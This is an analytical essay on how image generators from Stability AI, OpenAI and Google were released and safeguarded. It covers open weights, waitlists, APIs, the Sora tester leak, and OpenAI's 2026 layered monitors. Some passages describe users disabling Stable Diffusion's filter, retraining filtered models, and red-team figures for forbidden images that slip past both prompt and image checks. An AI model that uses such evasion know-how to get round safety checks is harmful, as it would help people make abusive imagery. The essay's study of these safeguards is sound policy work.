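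Because of this leak, Stability AI lost control of the weights only a few days earlier than planned. The leak would have mattered much more if the company had planned to hold the weights back for months, or had found a serious fault during testing.

The DreamStudio website restricted prompts for sexual or violent images, but the downloadable model would not, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). People tried the website shortly before the model's public release, but their use of it could not show what people would do with the unfiltered download.

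Runway, a partner of Stability AI that had helped build the model, also had a copy and later published version 1.5 itself. In *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion of the takedown request that followed, one user called Runway's release a "pirated copy". Another reported that Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had said the request was "reversed".

### A filter that users could switch off

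The Stable Diffusion download included a classifier, on by default, that checked finished images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that it removes "outputs that may not be desired by the model user" and that users can readily adjust it. Users could also disable it completely by changing a setting in the code. The filter helps people avoid seeing nudity by accident, but it doesn't protect a classmate from someone who wants to make a fake nude of them.

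The licence prohibited unlawful and exploitative uses, and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Stability AI could hardly enforce these terms on people running the model at home.

Mostaque explained the decision to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose article appeared in the Taipei Times (2022). Mostaque didn't want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models, and was more worried about the public lacking access to AI than about the harm the software could do. Mostaque said of fake images that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway" and that people would learn to distrust pictures. A few thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when the release would be safe. That was wider consultation than OpenAI's, though a project's own supporters are unlikely to oppose it.

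Mostaque expected 99% of users to have good intentions. Even if he was right, a user base the size of DALL·E 2's in September would include 15,000 people with bad intentions, and Stability AI couldn't suspend any of them.

Stability AI told the US Congress in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) that it released its models openly "to promote access for all". The company also had a commercial interest, since it planned to charge for special access and sell licences to generate famous characters.

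### The case against OpenAI

Casper and colleagues accept that OpenAI's controls worked on its own model. They knew of no clear case in which anyone had got DALL·E 2 to produce particularly offensive images. Reddit users who tried prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" reported failing, and often lost their accounts. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, reached a similar verdict three years later. Some researchers had got past the filters, but there was no evidence of anyone using DALL·E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. (Stephen Casper worked on both, so the second isn't an independent check.)

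Casper and colleagues object that these controls covered only one model. OpenAI showed that the technology worked, which makes it easier for others to raise money, and it published many details of its method. Stability AI then built a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. It did not have to accept OpenAI's terms, so it did not impose them on its own users. After that, the public's access to the technology depended on the least restrictive developer. They conclude that OpenAI shares responsibility for what people did with Stable Diffusion.

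They also criticize OpenAI for barely mentioning copycats in its risk report. This is a little harsh, since the report does warn about encouraging other developers to invest. But the warning also shows that OpenAI saw the problem and went ahead anyway.

The argument is against OpenAI's decision to announce DALL·E 2 and describe how it worked, not against limiting who could use the model. If OpenAI had published the paper and given everyone access on the first day, Stability AI could still have built the same thing, and OpenAI would also have had more abuse on its own service.

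### Would the copies have come anyway?

A similar downloadable model would probably have appeared without DALL·E 2, though perhaps later. Stability AI credits DALL·E 2 as one influence among several, but the core of Stable Diffusion came from latent diffusion, a method developed by researchers at LMU Munich and Runway. According to the timeline in Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, the latent diffusion code was public by December 2021, four months before DALL·E 2. The same timeline dates Midjourney's closed beta to March 2022, a month before OpenAI's announcement, which weakens Casper and colleagues' claim that Midjourney was a copycat. When Google published its Imagen paper in May without releasing the model, outsiders wrote their own code for it in three days.

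Writing the code was therefore not the main obstacle. Stability AI also needed data and about a month on a cluster of 4,000 high-end chips. DALL·E 2 may have made the most difference by showing what such spending could produce, which made the expense easier to justify. Any estimate of how much sooner Stable Diffusion appeared as a result would be a guess.

A commenter on the essay objected that if OpenAI hadn't built such a model, someone else would have. Casper and colleagues had already conceded that offensive image generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". So the two sides disagree mainly about how soon such generators would have arrived anyway, and whether the extra time would have been useful.

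OpenAI released its paper on 13 April 2022, according to the essay, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 131 days later. Casper and colleagues hoped that delays would give regulators and safety researchers time to catch up, but 131 days is short for that. Arkansas was one of the first places to make developers of image generators answerable for lacking reasonable safeguards, and it passed its law in April 2025, 32 months after Stable Diffusion's release.

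A delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. When a harm is growing, putting it off by 131 days avoids roughly 131 days of harm at the level it has since reached. According to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American child-protection centre, received 67,000 reports of child exploitation involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. At the 2024 rate, 131 days amounts to about 24,000 reports. This estimate is generous, because the reports also cover material such as grooming guides, and not all the images came from downloadable models.

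The delay also held back tools that need the weights. In September 2022, DreamBooth let people use three to five photographs to teach an image model what a particular person looks like. Kamachee and colleagues say early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, and that such tools extended it to anyone with a few pictures online.

### What open weights are good for

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the most careful account of the benefits.

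Outsiders can look inside an open model, test it without the developer's filters, and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models. The comparison of bias across four generations of Stable Diffusion described earlier would be difficult with DALL·E. To find out where a bias comes from, though, researchers usually need the training data as well as the weights. In December 2023 outsiders found child sexual abuse material in LAION, the public collection of images that Stability AI had used. They could not have checked a private collection in the same way.

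People can also run an open model on their own computers. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer had in 2022. The surgeons mentioned earlier, for example, could use an open model without sending patients' photographs to a company.

The third benefit is that no single company decides what images everyone may make. OpenAI's ban on pictures of ballot boxes applied to all its users, but a group that runs its own model can set its own rules. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for Stability AI in late 2023, Brooks adds that small firms can build on an open model without paying to train one. But Olson objected that handing out a tool isn't the same as democracy, which depends on governance, and that Stable Diffusion had very little governance.

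Brooks acknowledges that misuse is particularly hard to prevent with open models. Brooks proposes layers of defence: developers filter the training data, companies that host a model filter prompts and images, the law punishes users who misuse models, and other AI systems detect abuse. Someone running the model at home avoids the hosting companies' filters, so more depends on what the developer does before release.

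### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues argue for measuring an open model's danger by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools or closed models. They applied their six-step test of marginal risk to fake intimate images.

| Step | Result for fake intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
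| Assess the risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already allowed this; people made over 100,000 such images with one Telegram bot |
| List existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and a charity coordinates takedowns |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Users can adapt an open model to a specific person, non-experts can then use it, and guardrails are easy to avoid |
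| Judge how easy new defences would be | Nobody can stop the general models from spreading, but platforms can remove those tailored for abuse |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concludes that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" when used to make non-consensual intimate images. It finds the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders can use the same models. Of the seven earlier misuse studies it examines, six had not completed all the steps in its framework for assessing risk.

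They say the test is not a full guide to release decisions, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or account for harms nobody has thought of. It also works poorly when several developers release similar models in turn. The first release may add a lot of risk, but later ones add little because a similar model is already available. Every developer after the first can pass the test, even if their releases together keep abuse easy and make it more convincing. It would be fairer to ask what would happen if all the developers followed the same policy.

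Brooks also asked policymakers to assess "incremental risk", but only of catastrophic misuse. That limit could exclude fake intimate images, the harm for which the evidence against open models is strongest.

### Which models people use for abuse

People on both sides of the debate accept that downloadable models have contributed to this abuse. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported that people already use models with widely available weights to make sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* calls several other fears about open models overstated, but acknowledges that people have used these models to make vast amounts of such imagery.

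Researchers have also counted the models that people adapt for this purpose. According to a summary of Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the downloadable deepfake models identified in the study targeted women. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models that their makers openly advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, including 1,105 that sexualized minors and 935 that imitated real people. The most popular had more than 19 million downloads.

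Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model separately, as well as each copy on another site, and they called a model harmful if its use broke any of the major sites' rules. Three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of which may have been lawful, and over a third infringed intellectual property. But the researchers searched by keyword, so they missed models that weren't labelled with their purpose.

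Figures from child-protection bodies are less useful for showing which models are responsible. Kamachee and colleagues cite the IWF's report that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large mainly because the IWF found few such videos in 2024. Its total for 2025 was 8,029 images and videos, so it can't have found more than about 30 such videos the year before. The increase is still alarming, but the count doesn't separate material made with downloadable models from material made with hosted ones.

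Downloadable models don't have to match the best closed ones to enable this kind of abuse. A fake only has to look real enough to humiliate or deceive, and Kamachee and colleagues think image models reached that point in 2022. One of the models with over a million downloads in Wang and colleagues' study is based on SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Restricting a better model in 2026 can't take that older one out of use, though it may keep abusers from making more convincing images or editing photographs more easily.

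### What happened when Stability AI filtered its training data

Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users can't switch this off as they can a filter on finished images, but they can train the model further on new images. After users complained, the company seems to have included sexual images again in the training data for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

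| Generation | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Hits for three sexual search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | Over 179,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 between the first generation (1.x) and the second (2.x). Most of that fall occurred because people built far fewer models of any kind on 2.x. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x, a drop by a factor of 81. The remaining factor of about 2.4 reflects a smaller share of sexual models among those built on 2.x.

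Filtering may have driven users away. One Reddit user wrote that people abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content, though another said it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Either way, users could stay with version 1 because they already had it. The developer's choice of training data therefore matters most for the first good model that people can download, because any safer model released later has to compete with it.

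### Why restraint still helps

Kamachee and colleagues argue that restricting one model still helps after an unrestricted one is out, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles stop people like that. They reject the opposing view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They compare the situation to piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined people could still find the pirated copies.

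The analogy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. Grok provides more direct evidence. More than three years after Stable Diffusion's release, X users made thousands of sexualized images an hour once they could do it by replying to a post. An easy hosted tool wouldn't have caused such a surge if everyone who wanted these images had already been using downloaded models.

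Model-sharing sites can also make abuse less convenient by banning models, but users move banned models elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which left some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models in their study were still accessible through CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy, after the original site had banned them. A ban can still limit casual use, because a casual user may never hear of the archive.

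Wang and colleagues found two companies offering 3,930 of the harmful models through an API, so some people can use them without installing anything. This makes open models easier to abuse and reduces what other developers gain by restricting their own models. But authorities can pursue these companies because they run the models on servers.

### Did competition shorten OpenAI's waitlist?

OpenAI removed its waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. VentureBeat mentioned the rivals' launches but did not report that they caused the decision, so any link is an inference from the timing and the companies' incentives.

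Competition from Stable Diffusion probably led OpenAI to open DALL·E 2 to everyone sooner, but perhaps only by weeks. Miles Brundage spoke of colleagues who could see others catching up, and in September OpenAI again let users edit real faces, which Stable Diffusion's users could do without permission. But OpenAI had begun inviting a million people in July, a month before Stable Diffusion's weights were public, and opening to everyone was the obvious next step. It also didn't cut its price of about 13 cents for a prompt that returned four images, though DreamStudio charged just over one cent a prompt.

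If Stable Diffusion's release led a rival developer to end its waitlist earlier, the reason may not have been purely commercial. Once people could download Stable Diffusion, keeping them on a waitlist prevented less harm, because determined abusers had an alternative with no reviewers and a filter they could turn off. The waitlist also gave ordinary users a reason to try that alternative. A developer concerned only with safety might therefore have opened access earlier too. It would have had no similar reason to weaken its filters, which still stopped people who wouldn't bother to install another model.

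## How does a vetted preview compare with an API or with no release?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can open a preview to chosen people, sell other companies access through an API, or publish its results without letting outsiders use the model. OpenAI and Google tried all three with image models between April and November 2022. A preview gives the developer the clearest view of what each user does, while an API makes it easier for outsiders to test the model. Publishing without access offers neither benefit, but it prevents outsiders from misusing that model.

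### Why Google kept Imagen closed

Google announced its image model Imagen in May 2022, a month after OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to its first users. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) explained how Imagen worked and reported that people preferred its pictures to DALL·E 2's. They gave three main reasons for not releasing the code or a public demo.

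One concern was misuse, particularly harassment and misinformation, and the other was the training data. Google had used about 460 million captioned images from its own collections and 400 million from LAION. It had filtered only part of this data, and a recent audit of the LAION images had found pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes.

The third was that Imagen was bad at depicting people. Raters compared one of its images with a real photograph that had the same caption and chose the one that looked more real, so a perfect model would score 50%. Imagen scored 39.5% overall and 43.9% when the captions didn't mention people. In small internal tests, it also tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

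Any good image model can be misused, and a developer can reduce that risk by choosing its users. The model's faults are a better reason than misuse to keep it closed, because vetting users does not fix them.

But keeping Imagen closed also made those faults harder to study. Saharia and colleagues left a thorough analysis of bias to future work, and nobody outside Google could do it in the meantime. Outsiders had only Google's examples. The nine pictures at the front of the paper include a panda chef, swimming teddy bears and a brain riding a rocket, but no people. Solaiman warns about this kind of selection, which reveals little about a model's biases, though the paper does include some unselected samples later. Google could compare Imagen with DALL·E 2 because OpenAI's researchers let it use their model's images, but an outsider who doubted the result could not repeat the test.

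Because Google didn't release Imagen, nobody outside the company could misuse the model, but outsiders soon used the paper to write their own code for the method. Google could have prevented this by publishing less, though outsiders would then have had even less to check.

### How Google's image models reached the public

Saharia and colleagues said they would explore a way of opening models that balanced "the value of external auditing" against the risks of unrestricted access. Google's first limited opening was aimed at consumers rather than auditors. On 2 November 2022, Dean (2022), in *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide*, announced two demos for AI Test Kitchen, Google's app for trying out experimental AI. One would let users design a city, and the other a dancing monster. Users had to join a waitlist and wait for an email from Google before they could log in, according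 to Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing*. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022) reported that the app was in English only and covered six countries.

OpenAI had mainly limited who could use DALL·E 2, whereas Google also limited what people could generate. A tool for making cities and monsters is unlikely to produce a fake nude, and it avoids pictures of people, which Imagen did badly. But Google would have learned very little from it about how people would use the full model.

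Google then opened its models further, partly through other companies such as Canva and Snap, which used the Imagen API in products with millions of users. In December 2023 Google launched Imagen 2, at first only for approved customers of its cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023). Soon afterwards Google added the model to its chatbot, Bard, in most countries.

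Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* listed the company's precautions, including safer training data, red teaming, an invisible watermark, and filters against sexual images and pictures of named people. It gave no results on skin tone or gender stereotypes, so readers couldn't tell whether Google had fixed those faults or had decided to release the model anyway.

Google didn't open every new model to everyone. *A developer's guide to getting started with Imagen 3 on Vertex AI* (Nguyen, 2024) gave Imagen 3 the nearly contradictory description "generally available with an allowlist". Google says the Gemini image models that replaced Imagen allow pictures of people by default.

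### What a developer can't see through an API

OpenAI opened the DALL·E API to all its API customers on 3 November 2022. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that more than 3 million users were making over 4 million images a day. Both figures had doubled in the five weeks since the waitlist ended, before most companies could use the API. On the staffing assumptions used earlier, about 970 reviewers could have glanced at every image, and three could have judged a flagged 0.05%.

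An API can increase the volume of images faster because each customer brings its own users. Microsoft, for instance, was adding DALL·E to its Bing search engine and Edge browser. If a customer had 10 million users who each made one image a week, it would add about 1.4 million images a day, over a third of DALL·E's daily total at the time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI limited how many requests customers could send per minute, but nobody can tell from such a limit how many people are behind the requests.

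In the preview, OpenAI knew whom it had admitted and which account had sent each prompt. Through the API, it receives prompts from a company's software. If an app sends 20 requests in a day for sexual pictures of real people, OpenAI may not be able to tell whether they came from 20 curious users who each tried once or from one person working through a list of classmates, which would be far more worrying.

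The optional user identifier is meant to help with this. The customer runs each username or email address through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string but is hard to reverse. The customer sends that string with each request, so OpenAI can see that all 20 came from one person without learning the person's name. OpenAI can then block that person rather than the customer's whole organization, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains. Without identifiers, OpenAI has to either rely on the customer to find the culprit or cut off the app's innocent users too.

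Because the identifiers are optional, a company that cares little about abuse may not send them. A blocked user could also move to another app, where OpenAI might not recognize them. Requiring identifiers for image generation would fix the first problem with little burden on honest customers.

The API also made images harder to trace. OpenAI watermarked DALL·E 2's images during the beta but made the watermark optional for API customers, according to TechCrunch's *Now anyone can build apps that use DALL-E 2 to generate images*. Product manager Luke Miller said the company encouraged customers to disclose that images were AI-generated but didn't require the DALL·E 2 signature. Someone who found an abusive image without it would have been less likely to know where to report the image.

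### Who has to moderate

When OpenAI launched the API, it told customers that built-in measures such as filters for gore and hate symbols "will handle the challenging aspects of moderation". Its current advice gives customers much more to do. *Build with child safety in mind* makes them responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law, and suggests that they consider classifiers, human review of serious cases and limits on use for riskier products, including image generators. *Safety best practices* recommends requiring users to log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further.

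The newer division of work is more realistic. A customer can see whether a user posted a picture in its app and whether anyone complained, and a victim would probably complain to the app without knowing that it uses OpenAI's model. But OpenAI has more money and can compare abuse across many apps, while a three-person start-up may have nobody to review images. It would be a mistake for OpenAI to leave the job to customers just because they know their users better.

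Customers may also need more tools than OpenAI supplies. Its free moderation service has a category for sexual content involving minors, but this category covers only text. OpenAI therefore points customers to other organizations' image classifiers. It also suggests matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but these won't include fingerprints of newly generated images.

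Customers can also loosen OpenAI's own checks by choosing a less restrictive level of moderation than the default for its GPT image models. A careful customer could instead run its own preview by opening its API-based app to a small group first. TechCrunch expected Microsoft to introduce its DALL·E products slowly and some other companies to rush.

### What outsiders can check

An API is better than a preview for outside research because researchers can automate their tests. Solaiman notes, for example, that people used testing software from the research group EleutherAI to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. The later study of bias across four generations of Stable Diffusion used 8,000 images. Generating that many through the DALL·E API would have cost $160, at two cents each. A preview user who typed 50 prompts a day and received six images for each would have needed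 almost four weeks.

The preview's rules made such research harder still. OpenAI asked users not to share images with realistic faces, which included many of the pictures a researcher would need to demonstrate bias. Anyone who tested the filters by trying to make forbidden images also risked losing their account. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's May 2022 figures on flagged images largely on trust.

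OpenAI's answer was the separate programme it had promised researchers. A separate programme is a good idea because researchers' needs differ from other users'. Solaiman and colleagues, in their 2025 work on access, point out that some research, such as studying how a model works internally, requires the weights. A developer could give the weights to a few researchers under contract without yet releasing them to the public. It could also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test its safeguards in good faith.

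The difficulty with a vetted preview is choosing the researchers. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer may miss contributions it didn't foresee if it selects people by field of expertise. The developer may also prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, which is a reason to have someone else choose them, as the Stanford report proposed.

### Who has to wait

Most places in the first DALL·E 2 preview went to people with connections, and connections can help with an API too. Microsoft, already a major investor in OpenAI, was one of a few customers that built DALL·E into their products before the API opened to everyone. The others included the fashion platform CALA and the photo company Mixtiles. With Imagen 3, Google gave priority to businesses with "well-defined use cases", which are hard for an artist to offer if they want to experiment before deciding what to make.

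OpenAI's subsidy for artists lowered the price of DALL·E 2 but didn't shorten the wait. The wait lasted less than six months, which doesn't matter much to a hobbyist but matters more to a small company whose larger competitor is already building a product with the model. Reserving some early places for artists and small firms, and filling them by lottery, would help more than the subsidy.

### The Sora testers' protest

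Artists given early access may end up working unpaid. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it through Hugging Face (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). In an open letter, reproduced in Boucher (2024), they complained that hundreds of artists were testing the product without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, and that only a few, chosen through a competition, would have their films screened.

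The artists also accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They claimed that OpenAI was forcing testers to share only positive feedback, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI's Sora temporarily shut down after protests from artists* quotes them as objecting to how OpenAI had run the programme and how Sora was developing, but they weren't opposed to AI as an artistic tool.

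Latin Times reports that OpenAI denied any coercion or unfairness and credited hundreds of artists with helping it prioritize features and safeguards. This reply gives some support to the complaint about pay, because it confirms that the artists' work was useful. They did get free use of a tool that most people couldn't try, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI exploited them. But paying them would have been cheap. Artnet puts the number of selected artists at around 300, so $1,000 each would have cost about $300,000, or 0.0002% of the company's value.

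The alleged limits on feedback matter more for safety. If testers can publish only praise, the public sees a selection as flattering as Google's own images of pandas and teddy bears, and the preview publicizes the model without opening it to public scrutiny. A developer should let testers publish failures too, perhaps after a delay if the details would help people abuse the model.

Better terms might not have satisfied these artists. On their website, Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, they later asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to them if theirs wasn't off limits to OpenAI. Their objection is partly about training data, and a developer can't resolve that by paying its testers.

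In the protest, trusted users gave strangers access to Sora despite having been vetted, but they shared a connection to the hosted model rather than its weights. OpenAI was therefore able to end the access after about three hours by temporarily shutting Sora down. Stability AI couldn't cut off access this way when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked.

### When a model is available but hard to use

Some people still can't use a model after its waitlist ends. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish whether a model is available from whether people can use it. They group the factors affecting use into resourcing, such as money and hardware; technical usability, such as programming skill or being in a permitted country; and utility, such as whether the model works well in someone's language. In one of their examples, anyone may download the language model Llama 3.1 405B, but the graphics chips needed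 to run it cost at least $200,000.

Hosted image models have less obvious obstacles. OpenAI opened the DALL·E API to every customer, but an artist who couldn't program still had to use the website or wait for someone to build a suitable app. In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a thread on a Google forum, a company said that some of its clients required models hosted in Canada. Imagen 4 appeared to be the only image model that qualified, and Google was about to retire it. The company feared it would have to remove image generation for those clients, even though Google offered newer models.

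Removing obstacles to using a model also helps abusers. Solaiman and colleagues mention that minors have used deepfake apps built on image models to make sexual images of other minors. With an API, the customer designs the app's interface, so the model's developer has less control over how easy the app is to abuse.

A developer can move between these options, as OpenAI did when it released an API after its preview. It can also combine them, for example by letting outside auditors test a model that is closed to everyone else. The table compares the basic form of each option.

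| | Vetted preview | API | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The developer can close an account or the whole preview | The developer can cut off a customer, but may also cut off its innocent users | The developer can open the model later, but can't take back a published method |
| Visibility of misuse | Good, because each prompt comes from a known account | Partial, unless customers identify their users | None, because outsiders can't use the model |
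| Outside scrutiny | Only by people the developer admits, under its rules | Automated tests by any customer, but no access to the weights | Only of the results that the developer publishes |
| Who is excluded | People without connections and those still on the waitlist | People who can't program or pay, unless another company builds them an app | Everyone outside the developer |

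## What checks images now that new models open to everyone at once?

A developer that opens a hosted image model to everybody gives up most of the vetting and human review that a preview makes possible. OpenAI now relies instead on software that checks each finished image before the user sees it, and people review only a small share of cases afterwards. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, roughly 1% of the prompts meant to break its rules still ended in a forbidden image, but this figure doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

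### How image models launch in 2026

OpenAI introduced Images 2.6 in ChatGPT, the API and its coding tool Codex on the same day, 4 November 2026. The DALL·E 2 API had opened nearly seven months after the model's first preview. The gap was already much shorter in 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* reports that OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's image generator early that year and gave developers the same technology in April.

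Google and xAI don't rely much on chosen users for their current image models either, but some people do try a new model before it launches. For example, OpenAI had an expert on biological weapons examine pictures from Images 2.0. Members of the public may also test models without knowing which ones they are using. On Image Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare pictures from unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, Images 2.0 took first place within 12 hours of its launch, by the largest margin ever recorded. People may have been voting on its pictures before the launch, although a busy site might collect enough votes in half a day. One advantage of anonymous voting is that strangers write the prompts. But voters choose the picture they like best, so the results are weak evidence about safety.

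OpenAI's new models also often launch with stricter policies and more computing power for applying them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The company can then relax any rule that turns out to be too strict, so users may later be able to make things that were blocked when the model first opened to everyone.

OpenAI therefore learns from the public rather than from a hand-picked group, but a fault also reaches everyone at once. If OpenAI takes a day to fix it, people will have made more than half a billion images in the meantime.

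### The checks in order

Suppose that a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to put her in a bikini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published for the September launch, describe much the same sequence:

1. **Refusal.** Software compares the request with OpenAI's policies before sending it to the image model, and refuses it if it seems to break them.
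2. **Input check.** A second system, the monitor, reads the prompt and looks at any uploaded images. It can stop the model from generating anything.
3. **Output check.** The monitor looks at the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.
4. **Account review.** OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards and suspends some of the accounts responsible.
5. **Marks of origin.** OpenAI adds information to the image that can help people find out where it came from.

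With Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together. In the bikini request, neither is necessarily a problem alone, because the photograph is an ordinary portrait and a clothing company could write the same prompt for a picture of a mannequin.

Unlike the classifier that checked DALL·E 3's images, OpenAI's monitor is a reasoning model that can judge an image against a written policy. An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule means relabelling examples and retraining the classifier. With the monitor, OpenAI could change the policy's wording instead, for example to allow blood in medical diagrams. Help Net Security describes an internal OpenAI tool of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding consistent judgements. The monitor in the image models is probably the same tool or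 a closely related one.

Reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the user has received a response. Either shortcut would weaken the protection, because the smaller classifier could miss a bad image and a late check can't stop the user from saving one. OpenAI seems to avoid both for images, since its system cards say that the monitor checks all inputs and checks the output before the user sees it.

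The marks of origin help people who come across the image later. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it, so OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself. For Images 2.5 it adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark and applied it to images from both ChatGPT and the API. This improves on DALL·E 2, whose API customers could leave the watermark out. A watermark can help a journalist identify a fake photograph of a riot, but it does little for the colleague shown in a bikini, whose friends may already have seen the picture.

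### Where people still look

OpenAI doesn't mention anyone looking at an image before the user gets it. The system cards mention human reviewers only in the later review for biological misuse, where they work alongside automated systems. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) also describes human review of suspected child abuse, but experts look only after a classifier has flagged something.

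OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says in general terms that the company combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material. This leaves unclear whether a person would ever look at a suspected fake nude of an adult. Having people judge every flagged image could take hundreds of full-time reviewers, so OpenAI has a strong reason to leave most cases to software.

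When OpenAI finds that someone has uploaded or tried to generate child sexual abuse material, it bans them and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban the user. OpenAI bans companies that fail to deal with a persistent problem.

Since the experts see only what a classifier flags, the classifier largely determines which cases OpenAI finds. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, among images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. This would improve privacy and reduce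 the reviewers' workload, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI will find more victims.

OpenAI also published the classifier's recall for different groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are typical, it would miss abuse of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as abuse of children in those other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether those classifiers are any better.

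The classifier is free, but only for organizations that OpenAI has vetted. Although anyone can use the image generator, vetting the classifier's users makes sense because an abuser with access to it could keep altering an image until the classifier no longer flagged it.

### The April 2026 test

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones. An automated grader decided which of the resulting images broke the rules, and OpenAI then worked out how many of those images its checks would have caught. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model can reason and search the web before it generates an image.

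| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, how many the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| How many the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| How many at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| How many both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
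| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 forbidden images. The prompt check caught 60 of these, so having both is clearly worthwhile. But the two checks tended to miss the same images. Both missed 27, compared with the roughly 20 (12.7% × 22.8% of 685) expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

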